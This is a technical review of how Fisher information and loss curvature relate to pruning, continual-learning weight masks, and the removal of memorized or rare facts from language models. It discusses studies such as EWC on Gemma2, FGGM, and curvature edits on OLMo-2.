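When Subramanian and colleagues deleted the two largest down-projection weights from Llama-3.2-1B, its perplexity stayed at 11.96 to two decimal places. The average loss could still have risen by up to about 0.0008. In the earlier example of a fact that affects one token in a million, forgetting the fact completely raised the average loss by 0.000005, so a model could forget roughly 160 such facts without changing the reported perplexity. Deleting two weights probably didn't make the model forget that many facts, but pruning half of a model's weights might.

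The facts may not appear in the test text. The test portion of WikiText-2, the collection they used, contains roughly 250,000 words, so a token that occurs once in a million will most likely be missing from it. Broad benchmarks have the same weakness, because most of their questions are about things that appear in many texts.

*As easy as PIE* (2025) examines when pruned language models disagree with the originals on individual cases. This is closer to what unlearning research needs, because performance on a small group of questions can fall sharply with little effect on the average. To test a Fisher mask properly, one could delete or heavily round the low-scoring weights, test the model on common and rare facts separately, and compare the results with deleting the same number of weights at random. If the model lost rare facts first while perplexity stayed flat, the low-scoring weights would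 not be spare capacity.

Rounding a model's weights (quantization) can also bring back knowledge that the model seemed to have lost through unlearning, according to earlier work cited by Ataee and Triantafillou. This probably happens because unlearning moves many weights by less than the gap between adjacent rounded values, so they round to the same values as they would have without unlearning.

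## Experiments that protect high-scoring weights during further training

A Fisher mask freezes a model's high-scoring weights so that it keeps its old abilities while the other weights learn. Deleting a weight shows whether the model needs it, but not whether freezing it protects those abilities. If the Fisher diagonal finds the weights that general knowledge depends on, freezing the top-scoring half of a model should preserve that knowledge better than freezing a random half. One can test this by training two copies of the model on the same new data, each with one of these halves frozen.

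Few experiments on language models do this. Most compare protected training with ordinary training, which leaves every weight free.

### Why beating unprotected training proves little

Almost any restraint on training reduces forgetting, even one based on a wrong ranking of the weights. Suppose a model has two weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, that start at 0, and new training pulls both toward 1. The new task's loss is $\tfrac12(1-\theta_1)^2+\tfrac12(1-\theta_2)^2$, which starts at 1. Moving the weights damages an old ability by $\tfrac12(4\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$, so the first weight matters four times as much to that ability as the second. Adding a penalty of $\tfrac12 c_i\theta_i^2$ to the loss for each weight makes weight $i$ stop at $1/(1+c_i)$.

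| Penalty | $c_1$ and $c_2$ | New-task loss left | Damage to old ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 0 | 2.500 |
| Correct ranking | 4 and 1 | 0.445 | 0.205 |
| Equal for both weights | 2 and 2 | 0.444 | 0.278 |
| Reversed ranking | 1 and 4 | 0.445 | 0.520 |

The three penalties allow almost the same amount of new learning. The reversed ranking protects the wrong weight most, yet it prevents 79 percent of the damage from unprotected training. Someone who compared only those two runs would conclude that the reversed ranking works. The benefit of ranking the weights correctly is the difference between the results for the correct penalty (0.205) and the equal penalty (0.278).

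A lower learning rate can have the same effect as the equal penalty. Training without a penalty gives the same two losses if it stops when each weight has moved a third of the way. *From Weights to Features* (2026), on continual learning in language models, makes the more general point that a model can forget less simply by learning less.

The effect can be large. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, trained the chat model OLMo 2 7B on text in Igbo, a Nigerian language. When every weight could change, training on 200 million tokens cut the model's score on IFEval, an English test of following instructions, from 67.5 to 36.9 percent. After 20 million tokens the score was 64.5 percent, but the model had also learned less Igbo, with a translation score of 30.9 compared with 36.7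 after the longer training. A test of a method for preventing forgetting therefore has to measure how much the model learned as well as how much it kept.

Freezing weights at random also helps. *TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark in which a model is trained on eight datasets in turn, including science questions, meeting summaries, Python code and arithmetic. *HFT* (Hui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used it to train Llama-2-Chat-7B while freezing a randomly chosen half of the weights for each task. After the last task, the average score across all eight was 51.3, compared with 45.7 for ordinary training. Scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 5.6 percent, compared with 10.2 percent for ordinary training.

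The result depended on how they chose the random half. Freezing half of the matrices of each type gave the 51.3, freezing every other layer gave 47.9, and freezing matrices picked from anywhere in the model gave 46.9. A fair random control should therefore freeze as many weights in each matrix as the mask it is meant to test.

For methods such as EWC, which limit changes to weights without freezing them, the equivalent control is a penalty that pulls all weights toward their old values with equal strength. *Evaluating the Impact of Task Granularity on Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) includes this control alongside EWC and notes that ordinary weight decay is no substitute, because it pulls weights toward zero rather than their earlier values. The strengths of the EWC penalty and the uniform penalty also need to be tuned separately.

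Weighting the penalty by the Fisher diagonal has helped in small networks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that EWC did better than a uniform penalty on their digit tasks. On image benchmarks, Li and colleagues found that weighting the penalty by the Fisher or by Adam's record of squared gradients did significantly better than treating all weights equally. The Fisher ranking therefore carries some information about which weights to hold still, at least in image classifiers.

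Replay, which mixes some old data into the new training, shows whether protecting weights is worthwhile when old data are available, though it doesn't test the ranking. In the original TRACE experiments, replay raised the final average for Llama-2-Chat-7B from 48.7 to 55.5. Hui and colleagues got 54.3 with replay, 3 points more than with their best random half.

### Elastic weight consolidation on Gemma2

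Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, applied EWC to all of the roughly 2 billion parameters in the chat model Gemma2-2b-it. They wanted to improve its Lithuanian without losing its knowledge in English. They trained it on the first 10 percent of the Lithuanian part of CulturaX, a collection of web text, and scored each parameter by its entry in the empirical Fisher diagonal, computed on MMLU questions.

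They trained the model with six penalty strengths: 0, $10^2$, $10^3$, $10^6$, $10^9$ and $10^{12}$. They tested each version on seven benchmarks in both languages: MMLU, ARC-Easy (science), Belebele (reading), GSM8K (school mathematics), HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), and TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods). They present the scores before and after training in charts, not a table.

Without the elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalty, accuracy dropped significantly. EWC reduced this drop on all seven English benchmarks, and the model kept its mathematical ability at penalty strengths above $10^6$. English perplexity moved back toward the original model's as the penalty grew. EWC also improved scores on the Lithuanian versions of five benchmarks. At the highest penalty strengths, the model barely changed, and the perplexity of its Lithuanian answers got worse.

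Evidence for the ranking of weights has to come from the middle of the penalty range, where the model kept its English and still learned Lithuanian. Good English results at the strongest settings are not evidence for the ranking, because if every weight has a positive Fisher score, a large enough penalty returns the original model whatever those scores are. A uniform penalty would also have a middle range, but Šliogeris and colleagues did not try one.

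The improvement in Lithuanian is also ambiguous. They suggest that EWC helps by limiting changes to the weights that matter for knowledge of particular subjects. But the training text was in Lithuanian, and if limiting changes improves scores even in that language, training without EWC was probably changing the weights too much. A smaller learning rate might have fixed that, but they used the same rate, 0.0002, at every penalty strength.

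MMLU appears in both the data used to compute the scores and the tests of retention. Šliogeris and colleagues acknowledge this overlap but include MMLU anyway because they consider the result interesting. The penalty can't teach the model any answers, since it only pulls weights toward their old values. However, it gives the most protection to the weights that affect the model's answers to MMLU questions, so MMLU is a poor test of whether the protection extends to general knowledge. Several of the other benchmarks share its multiple-choice format. GSM8K, which requires a worked answer, is probably the most independent of the seven, and its result is encouraging.

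The study does not compare EWC with a random mask, a uniform penalty, a smaller learning rate or replay. It shows that EWC can run on a whole language model and reduce forgetting, but not that the Fisher scores cause the reduction.

### Fisher-Guided Gradient Masking

*FGGM* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the Fisher diagonal for the same purpose but reverses the usual procedure. Fisher-Guided Gradient Masking computes scores on the new task's data, trains the high-scoring weights and freezes the low-scoring ones. Its main practical advantage is that it needs no old data.

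For each new task, the method computes the empirical Fisher diagonal on the training examples. Within each weight matrix, it sums the scores of the weights that feed each output neuron, so each row is either trained or frozen as a whole. It sets the cutoff at a quantile of the scores, so the cutoff adapts to each task. During training, it sets the gradients of the frozen rows to zero.

A setting called $\alpha$ determines how many parameters to freeze. Tan and colleagues use 0.7 and say this leaves the top 30 percent trainable, but their printed formula would leave the top 70 percent trainable. The results fit their explanation better, since raising $\alpha$ makes the model learn less new material and retain more of what it already knew.

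They trained Qwen2-1.5B on the TRACE tasks and measured general ability as the average of six other benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K.

| Method | General ability | TRACE tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.45 | 31.19 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.89 | 49.22 |
| EWC | 50.81 | 49.69 |
| Replay | 53.66 | 51.64 |
| MIGU | 55.21 | 44.08 |
| FGGM, 30% trainable | 55.75 | 46.00 |
| FGGM, 50% trainable | 53.81 | 49.56 |

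FGGM scored 55.75 on general ability, compared with 50.89 for ordinary fine-tuning, a relative gain of 9.6 percent. Most of that gain is improvement over the original model rather than retention, since ordinary fine-tuning lowered the original score by only 1.56 points and FGGM finished 3.30 points above it. Some of the TRACE tasks may have taught skills that the general benchmarks also measure, such as arithmetic, and gentler training might preserve more of that benefit.

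The model also learned less of the new material, scoring 46.00 on TRACE against 49.22. The version with half the parameters trainable gives a fairer comparison, because it learned slightly more than ordinary fine-tuning and still scored 2.9 points higher on general ability. Replay matched that version on general ability and scored 2 points higher on the new tasks.

MIGU, the closest competitor, chooses what to train by the size of each linear layer's outputs, without using gradients. FGGM beat it by 0.5 points on general ability and by 1.9 points on TRACE, a relative gain of 4.4 percent. On Qwen2-7B, the advantages were 1.9 and 2.1 points. Since FGGM did better on both measures, it didn't preserve general ability by learning less. In a test with a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on code, FGGM also learned more and forgot less than both MIGU and ordinary fine-tuning. These results are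 reasonable evidence that squared gradients are a somewhat better basis than output sizes for choosing which weights to train, although the tables don't include margins of error.

The comparison has no random mask, which is a serious gap given how well random halves did on the same benchmark. The gap is more serious because much of the protection evidently comes from how many weights stay frozen. In the results for different values of $\alpha$, general ability rose from 53.81 to 57.65 as the trainable share fell from 50 to 10 percent, while the TRACE score fell from 49.56 to 40.12. The EWC result isn't a fair test of Fisher protection either, because EWC scored the weights on earlier TRACE tasks and not on text that represents general ability.

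FGGM's success also casts doubt on the usual reading of the Fisher diagonal. Ataee and Triantafillou found that very different texts share many of their top-scoring weights. If that holds for larger sets of weights, FGGM trains many of the weights that EWC would protect, yet general ability doesn't suffer. This may be because training high-scoring weights is efficient, so the model can fit the new task with smaller changes overall. Weights could then be sensitive on every kind of text without needing protection during further training.

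### One hundred tasks in a row

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested EWC over a much longer sequence in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 sets of questions and answers, one after another, and then tested it on all of them. They did this with three datasets: random codes, invented facts, and real facts that the model had failed to produce beforehand. They froze the original weights and trained only LoRA adapters, so EWC protected recently memorized answers rather than the general knowledge from pretraining.

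Their version, online EWC, keeps one running total of Fisher scores instead of a separate penalty for each task. The size of the scores can vary greatly between tasks, so they rescale each task's scores before adding them:

$$\hat F_{t,i}=F_{t,i}\,\frac{\bar F_1}{\bar F_t}.$$

Here $F_{t,i}$ is the empirical Fisher score of weight $i$ on task $t$, and $\bar F_t$ is the average score over all the adapter weights. Rescaling gives every task the same average score as the first task, so no task dominates just because its gradients were large. It doesn't change the order of the weights within a task, so if a weight scores misleadingly low because the model has memorized the answer it supports, rescaling won't correct its rank.

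The table shows the percentage of all the answers that the model still remembered after the last task, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Random codes | Invented facts | Real facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Online EWC | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| Replay | 4.2 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Replay with merged adapters | 16.6 | 32.4 | 48.2 |

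Ordinary training preserved almost nothing except the last of the 100 equal-sized tasks, since its score was close to the 1 percent that a model would get by remembering only that task. EWC preserved the equivalent of about three more tasks on the two sets of facts and none on the random codes. Replay did better on all three datasets, even though it used no stored examples, only 300 practice sequences that the previous version of the model generated before each new task. Merging each finished adapter into the model and starting a new one improved replay much further.

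EWC also interfered with learning. Immediately after each task, the model recalled an average of 86.0 percent of the random codes and 89.2 percent of the invented facts, compared with 97.4 and 96.0 percent under ordinary training. Recall of the codes varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points. The reason for the interference is unclear from the paper. An appendix groups this experiment with ones that merge the adapter after each task, while the results table lists it as EWC alone. If each task did start with a new adapter, each stored score would apply to a new weight with a different role, which could easily interfere with learning.

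Synaptic Intelligence is the closest thing to a control for the ranking. It applies the same kind of penalty but scores a weight by how much its movement reduced the loss during training. The Fisher scores did better on invented facts and about equally well on real ones. However, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried only one penalty strength for each method, and van de Ven's experiments on image classifiers showed that the best strength can depend heavily on how the scores are computed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also didn't test a uniform penalty or a random mask. Their results are a fair reason to prefer replay for this kind of memorization, but they don't establish whether EWC's small benefit came from the ranking or just from limiting how far the weights moved.

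### A direct comparison with random masks

Yamaguchi and colleagues ran an experiment very close to the ideal one. Before training OLMo 2 7B on Igbo, they scored its weights using 500 examples from its original instruction-tuning data. They then froze half of the columns in each weight matrix, where a column is the set of weights that multiply one input, and trained the rest on 200 million tokens. They repeated this with different ways of choosing which columns to freeze.

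Three of the rules use the model's inputs or gradients on the old data. The Fisher rule adds up the squared gradients in each column. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and adds up the results. The rule called SparseGPT uses only the average squared input. Of the other two rules, one chooses columns by the size of their weights alone, and the other chooses them at random. In the table, the average drop covers eight tests in English, and the last column is a score for translation into Igbo.

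| How they chose the frozen columns | IFEval | GSM8K | MMLU | Average drop | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 67.5 | 79.6 | 61.8 | – | 23.0 |
| Fisher | 66.9 | 74.7 | 60.9 | 3.5% | 37.1 |
| Wanda | 67.0 | 75.6 | 60.3 | 4.0% | 37.1 |
| SparseGPT | 67.8 | 75.1 | 60.4 | 4.3% | 37.2 |
| Random | 56.4 | 68.0 | 59.7 | 13.5% | 37.3 |
| Weight size | 49.7 | 63.8 | 59.2 | 17.9% | 36.6 |

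Protecting the columns chosen by Fisher score preserved the model's English much better than protecting random columns. The model learned to translate into Igbo about equally well either way, so the difference can't be explained by it learning less. This is the best evidence so far that high Fisher scores mark weights worth protecting in a language model of this size. It comes from one model and one new language, though choosing columns by the Wanda rule also beat choosing them at random by a wide margin across five languages and on a 13-billion-parameter model.

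The gradients themselves contributed little. SparseGPT's rule ignores them and did almost as well, and a short calculation shows why. For a weight with input $x_j$ and output gradient $h_i$, the squared gradient on one token is $h_i^2x_j^2$. Adding up a column gives

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}[h_i^2x_j^2]=\mathbb{E}\big[\|h\|^2x_j^2\big].$$

If the size of the output gradient is unrelated to the size of input $j$, the right-hand side is the average squared input times the same number for every column. The Fisher rule then ranks the columns exactly as SparseGPT's rule does. Squaring one gradient for a whole text would add cross terms between tokens, but the similar results suggest these terms didn't matter much here.

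Large inputs are a good reason to freeze a column whether or not it holds any knowledge. When training changes a matrix, its output changes by the sum, over columns, of each column's change multiplied by its input. Adam tends to move weights by similar amounts, so the columns with the largest inputs disturb the output most, and freezing them keeps the model steadier on ordinary text. One of Tan and colleagues' variants fits this account. It chose which columns to train by Fisher score, which would tend to pick those with large inputs, and general ability fell from 55.75 to 53.16.

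Protecting the Fisher columns also helped most with abilities other than factual knowledge. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's chat responses with another model's, the win rate fell from 32.6 percent to 26.3 with Fisher columns protected and to 12.5 with random ones protected. That test accounts for more than half of the average drop with random columns. On MMLU, the closest of the eight to a test of general knowledge, protecting Fisher columns saved only 1.2 points relative to protecting random ones. Ordinary training on Igbo text seems to disrupt how the model responds in English more than what it knows. None of the eight tests focuses on rare facts.

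Freezing individual weights worked much less well than freezing whole columns. When Yamaguchi and colleagues used Wanda's scores to choose individual weights, the IFEval score fell to 45.7 percent. The average drop across the eight tests was about 20 percent, worse than with random columns. One likely reason is that Wanda gives small weights low scores, so it can leave many weights free in a column with a very large input, and changes to those weights still disturb the output. They didn't test individual weights chosen at random or by Fisher scores, which don't depend directly on a weight's size. Unlearning methods often select individual weights, so the good result for whole columns may not carry over to them.

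## Whether rare facts lie where average curvature is low

The freezing experiments did not test rare facts. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) deleted the parts of a language model's weights that least affect its average loss. The model stopped reciting most of the text it had memorized word for word. It also lost some of its factual knowledge and about a third of its arithmetic ability, but its reasoning mostly survived.

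### How the edit works

The method relies on K-FAC. Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens of training text through OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data are public. For each MLP matrix $W$, they averaged $aa^\top$ over the input vectors $a$ to get $A$, and $hh^\top$ over the output gradients $h$ to get $G$. They computed the gradients for tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, so the result approximates the true Fisher.

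Let $v_j$ be the eigenvectors of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and let $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The weight matrix is then a sum of components:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top,\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top W v_j.$$

Each component $u_iv_j^\top$ is a pattern across the whole matrix, and its K-FAC curvature is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The edit ranks the components by curvature, keeps the highest until they reach a chosen share of the total, and sets the coefficients $C_{ij}$ of the rest to zero. Suppose the eigenvalues are 5 and 1 for $G$ and 10 and 1 for $A$. The four components then have curvatures of 50, 10, 5 and 1, and the first accounts for 76 percent of the total. A threshold of 60 percent would keep only the first component and delete the other three.

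This ranking does not depend on the size of $C_{ij}$. The pruning formula predicts damage of $\tfrac12\lambda_i\mu_jC_{ij}^2$, so deleting a large coefficient in a flat direction can do more harm than deleting a small one in a curved direction. A mask built from raw Fisher scores also leaves out the size of the weights.

Merullo and colleagues edited the gate and up projections in layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32, keeping 60 percent of the curvature in each matrix. The procedure doesn't need a list of passages to remove, but they used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit and how strongly, according to *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary from their employer, Goodfire.

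### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

Earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorized example is sharply curved. Memorized text can still lie where average curvature is low because, as Merullo and colleagues point out, each passage is sharp in its own direction. Suppose a model has seen 10,000 passages, and one memorized passage has a curvature of 100 along a direction that affects no other passage. The average curvature along that direction is 0.01. A mechanism that every passage uses, with a curvature of 1 each time, has an average curvature of 1. The memorized passage's direction is therefore 100 times flatter than the shared one on average, even though it is 100 times sharper on the passage itself. Rare tokens get low average scores in the same way.

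Averaging reduces the contribution of these individual directions by a factor of about the number of examples, according to *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026). Merullo and colleagues write that the directions largely cancel in the average, which is imprecise because squared gradients are never negative and so can't cancel.

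Some of the evidence that single memorized examples are sharp is indirect. Two of the studies that Merullo and colleagues cite measured how the loss curves when the input changes, not when the weights change. Merullo and colleagues mention this difference but consider it unimportant here. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) also measures curvature with respect to the input. It reports higher curvature for image generators trained on 10,240 celebrity faces than for ones trained on as many ImageNet pictures. By its measure, the face generators memorized 23 to 40 percent and the ImageNet generators almost nothing.

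Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, measured how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights themselves in the Pythia models. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss was unusually sensitive on memorized passages that occurred more than five times in the training data. It was less sensitive late in training on memorized passages that occurred five times or fewer. So the loss on rare passages, which matter most here, may not have especially high curvature even when measured on those passages alone.

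A direction that matters only to rare text has low average curvature, even if its curvature on that text is high, because rare text contributes little to the average. A direction that does nothing also has low average curvature, so only an experiment that removes low-curvature directions can show whether they store anything.

### What the model lost

Merullo and colleagues tested recitation on two collections. The first contained web passages from the training data, and the model had to continue a 64-token prompt with the exact next 48 tokens. They tuned the edit on half of these passages and tested it on the other half. The second collection contained historical quotations, and the model had to supply the last eight tokens of each. They used this collection only for testing.

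They compared the curvature edit with two other methods. The singular-value edit also splits each matrix into components, but it ranks them by size and needs no data. BalancedSubnet learns a mask over individual MLP weights that raises the loss on known memorized passages while keeping it low on other text. The table shows the share of passages the model recites exactly and its perplexity on ordinary text.

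| Model and edit | Web passages | Quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| OLMo-2 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| Curvature | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| Singular values | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |
| BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |

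The quotations are the more impressive result, because the curvature edit suppressed them without anyone specifying which text to suppress. However, the singular-value edit, which doesn't use curvature, did about as well on the larger model. Curvature had a clear advantage only on the quotations in the smaller model. Merullo and colleagues suggest that ranking by curvature and ranking by singular value may give roughly the same order, because a trained matrix may respond most strongly to its most common inputs, but they did not test this directly.

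The rise in perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84 means that the average loss on ordinary text went up by about 0.18 per token, a substantial increase. Each flat component may matter little by itself, but together they helped the model predict ordinary text.

The table below gives the 7B model's accuracy on some of the other tests. The "open-book" version of TriviaQA supplies a relevant Wikipedia page with each trivia question, and the "closed-book" version makes the model answer from memory.

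| Test | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| TriviaQA, open-book | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| PopQA (facts, closed-book) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

In a selection of such tests summarized by Merullo and colleagues, the edited model kept 95 to 106 percent of its original accuracy on logical reasoning, 93 to 99 percent on open-book questions, 74 to 86 percent on closed-book facts, and 66 to 74 percent on arithmetic. Multistep arithmetic, which was not in that selection, dropped to 40 percent. On one school math problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before and wrote down the correct sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260.

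The gap between the two versions of TriviaQA is the most relevant result for facts. The edited model had lost some of the knowledge it could previously recall without a text. It could still find answers in a text it was given, so it hadn't simply become worse at handling questions.

It is less certain that the model lost this knowledge because the deleted components had low curvature. The benchmark results cover only the curvature edit and BalancedSubnet. They don't include the singular-value edit or random deletion of equally many components, so facts and arithmetic might simply be the first abilities to suffer when three late layers are damaged. BalancedSubnet is only a partial control because it changes far fewer weights, and its results on facts are mixed. It did little harm on TriviaQA and PopQA, but on a third closed-book test, of factual relations, its reported score is 0.268, compared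 with 74.855 for the unedited model, which is a heavy loss whether 0.268 is a percentage or a fraction.

Measurements inside the unedited model give some support to the curvature explanation. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, memorized text activated the flattest half of the directions 23 percent more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the most curved tenth 26 percent more strongly. Editing also lowered performance most on the tests whose text activated the flat directions more strongly. For example, memorized passages activated these directions about 1.6 times as strongly as questions from OpenBookQA, a science test on which accuracy barely changed.

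### Common and rare facts

Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of factual relation to see which facts were most easily lost. Overall accuracy fell from 74.9 to 64.4 percent, but the losses were uneven. Accuracy changed by a few points or not at all for the relations they rank as most frequent, including those between countries and their largest cities and between bands and their lead singers. It fell by 78 percent of its original value for the relation between companies and their chief executives, one of the least frequent.

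One would expect this pattern if the model kept rare facts in flat directions and common facts in shared, more curved ones. But the ranking by frequency is only approximate. Merullo and colleagues took it from OLMo-1, an earlier model with different training data. It ranks relations by how readily that model represented them in a simple linear form, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that this is not exactly frequency.

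Relations also differ in other ways. There are far more companies than countries, chief executives change, and guessing a country's capital often gives its largest city. If the model knew few of the answers before the edit, a relative fall of 78 percent could be a small fall in percentage points. A stronger test would compare common and rare facts within one relation, such as the chief executives of famous and obscure companies. It would count how often each fact appears in the model's own training data and include only facts the model knew before the edit.

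### From directions to single weights

Merullo and colleagues deleted directions, each of which mixes all the weights in a matrix, so their results do not carry over directly to low-scoring single weights. The connection between the two follows from a standard identity. Let $c_k$ be the curvature along the $k$-th main direction of the Fisher matrix, and let $q_{ki}$ be the entry for weight $i$ in that direction. Then

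$$F_{ii}=\sum_k c_k\,q_{ki}^2,\qquad \sum_k q_{ki}^2=1.$$

A weight's score is therefore a weighted average of the curvatures of the directions that involve it. None of these curvatures is negative, so a weight can have a very low score only if it lies almost entirely in flat directions. If flat directions hold rare facts, low-scoring weights plausibly hold some of them.

A weight that lies mostly in flat directions can still have a high Fisher score. If 1 percent of a weight's squared length lies along a direction with curvature 1,000, and the other 99 percent lies along directions with curvature 0.001, its score is about 10. That is 10,000 times the score of a weight that lies wholly in the flat directions. A mask that freezes high-scoring weights would freeze this one, although it lies almost entirely in flat directions. Rare facts could be stored partly in many such weights, and unlearning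 that changes only low-scoring weights would leave that part intact.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi et al., 2026) provides evidence that this difference matters in practice. Its method takes the gradient that makes a model worse on the forget set and multiplies it by the inverse of the curvature on the retain set, so that the model moves furthest where the retain set constrains it least. The paper tests several estimates of the curvature on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns facts about invented authors and must then forget some of them. With Phi-1.5, a small language model, K-FAC worked much better than the diagonal. The diagonal could eventually make the model answer as if it had never seen the forgotten authors, but it did far more damage to the rest of its behavior.

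Single weights can still be enough to stop a model from reciting. Eichin and colleagues scored each weight by how much a training step on a memorized passage, acting through that weight, would lower the loss on the same passage. For small steps with Adam, this contribution is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{g_i^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_i}},$$

where $g_i$ is the weight's gradient on the passage and $\hat v_i$ is its average squared gradient on general training text. The score is thus a close relative of the ratios that selective unlearning methods use, with a diagonal Fisher-like term in both the numerator and the denominator. A weight scores highly if it matters to the memorized passage and has a modest average elsewhere.

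In Pythia-1B, setting the highest-scoring 0.002% or so of the weights outside the embeddings to zero was enough to stop the model from reciting any of the memorized passages in the sample. The loss on other passages rose by less than 0.1. But those weights probably don't contain the text of the passages. Most of them were in attention layers, and in models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling one attention head was enough to stop the recitation. If reciting many unrelated passages depends on the same head, that head is more likely to help the model recite than to store all the passages.

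### Where memorized text is in a network

Researchers had tried to trace memorized text to particular neurons or weights well before these experiments. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2024) introduced two benchmarks for these methods. INJ tests whether a method can find weights where the researchers put information, and DEL tests what happens when they remove the neurons a method selects. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods found neurons that contributed to a memorized passage, but removing those neurons often affected the model's memory of other passages too.

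Later studies differ on which layers matter for recitation. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes one that linked recitation to larger gradients in the lower layers and to a particular attention head there, and another that reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers. A third found that a memorized paragraph depends on many separate triggers in the prompt, and that the model's ordinary language ability fills the gaps between them. Merullo and colleagues got their best results from late MLP layers, whereas Eichin and colleagues found the strongest signs of memorization in early ones. These differences may partly reflect the type of intervention, since one can stop a recitation at any layer it passes through.

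Eichin and colleagues also compared the gradient of each passage with the updates from other training text. For memorized passages that occurred often, the gradient and the updates tended to conflict, so the model needed repeated exposure to retain those passages. For rare memorized passages, the gradient and the updates were on average close to perpendicular. They conclude that rare memories occupy a part of the parameter space that other training leaves mostly unchanged, which would explain how a model can retain a passage that appeared only a few times in training.

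That fits the idea of flat directions but doesn't prove it. An average angle near 90 degrees can result from conflicts and agreements that cancel out, and a direction with large gradients of both signs would not be flat. Rare passages that the model had not memorized were also close to perpendicular, so this property doesn't distinguish them from memorized ones. The experiment used only 32 passages of each kind.

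### Follow-up tests of the curvature account

Bernstein and colleagues removed one source of doubt by computing the exact Fisher matrix for each layer instead of relying on K-FAC, which was possible because their networks were small. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 together with 500 images of random noise, each with an arbitrary label that the network could only memorize. Then they kept only the most curved directions of one layer at a time.

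In the first layer, keeping about 45 directions gave nearly full accuracy on real images, but the network classified fewer than 30 percent of the noise images correctly. In the last layer, keeping more directions raised accuracy on both kinds of image together, so curvature couldn't separate them. A cutoff that spares general ability in one layer may therefore do nothing useful in another.

The data used to compute the Fisher also mattered. In a second experiment, 10 percent of the real training images had wrong labels. When the Fisher was computed only on correctly labeled images, the curved directions across the whole network favored the correct labels, but most of the separation between correct and wrong labels disappeared when the mislabeled images were included. Something similar could happen with a language model if the scoring text contained many copies of a memorized passage, because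 the passage would no longer be rare in the text being averaged over.

Bernstein and colleagues also tested whether memorized examples have separate directions. They took the Fisher matrix for one noise image and deleted its nine most curved directions from the network. Accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100 to 75.6 percent. Doing the same for a real image barely affected the other real images. The memorized images shared some of their directions, as Chang and colleagues' results suggest memorized passages do. So deleting one rare fact could damage others, even if common knowledge survives.

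In an experiment from the same paper, a small transformer learned to infer numerical rules from examples in its prompt. With enough training, it memorized the rules in its training set and became worse at new ones. Keeping only the curved directions in one MLP layer recovered about half of the lost ability but worsened performance on the memorized rules. Applying the same edit to the attention layer in that block only made performance worse. In the paper's theoretical model, a useful pattern with a weak enough signal becomes mixed with the noise in flat directions. Low curvature can therefore mark general knowledge that the data support only weakly, as well as memorized details.

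The best comparison in larger language models comes from Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget 10 percent of the invented authors in TOFU, allowing the weights to move only in directions of low curvature on the retain set, as estimated with K-FAC. They repeated the training with the same number of random directions, and again with the same number of high-curvature directions. The model forgot more with the low-curvature directions than with either alternative, and it kept its other abilities. With the random or high-curvature directions, it lost general ability at the highest learning rate.

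Changing flat directions caused more forgetting than changing random ones, which suggests that the flat directions gave better access to the facts themselves. If they were merely safe to change, one might expect random directions to cause as much forgetting, with more side effects. The stronger forgetting does not prove that the facts were stored there, because a model can also stop giving an answer when training adds something that blocks it. The model had also learned these facts recently, in fine-tuning, and a model may store such facts differently from rare facts it learned in pretraining. Ikram and colleagues showed that one can write new facts into flat directions, but not that ordinary training puts them there.

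### Whether the removed text could come back

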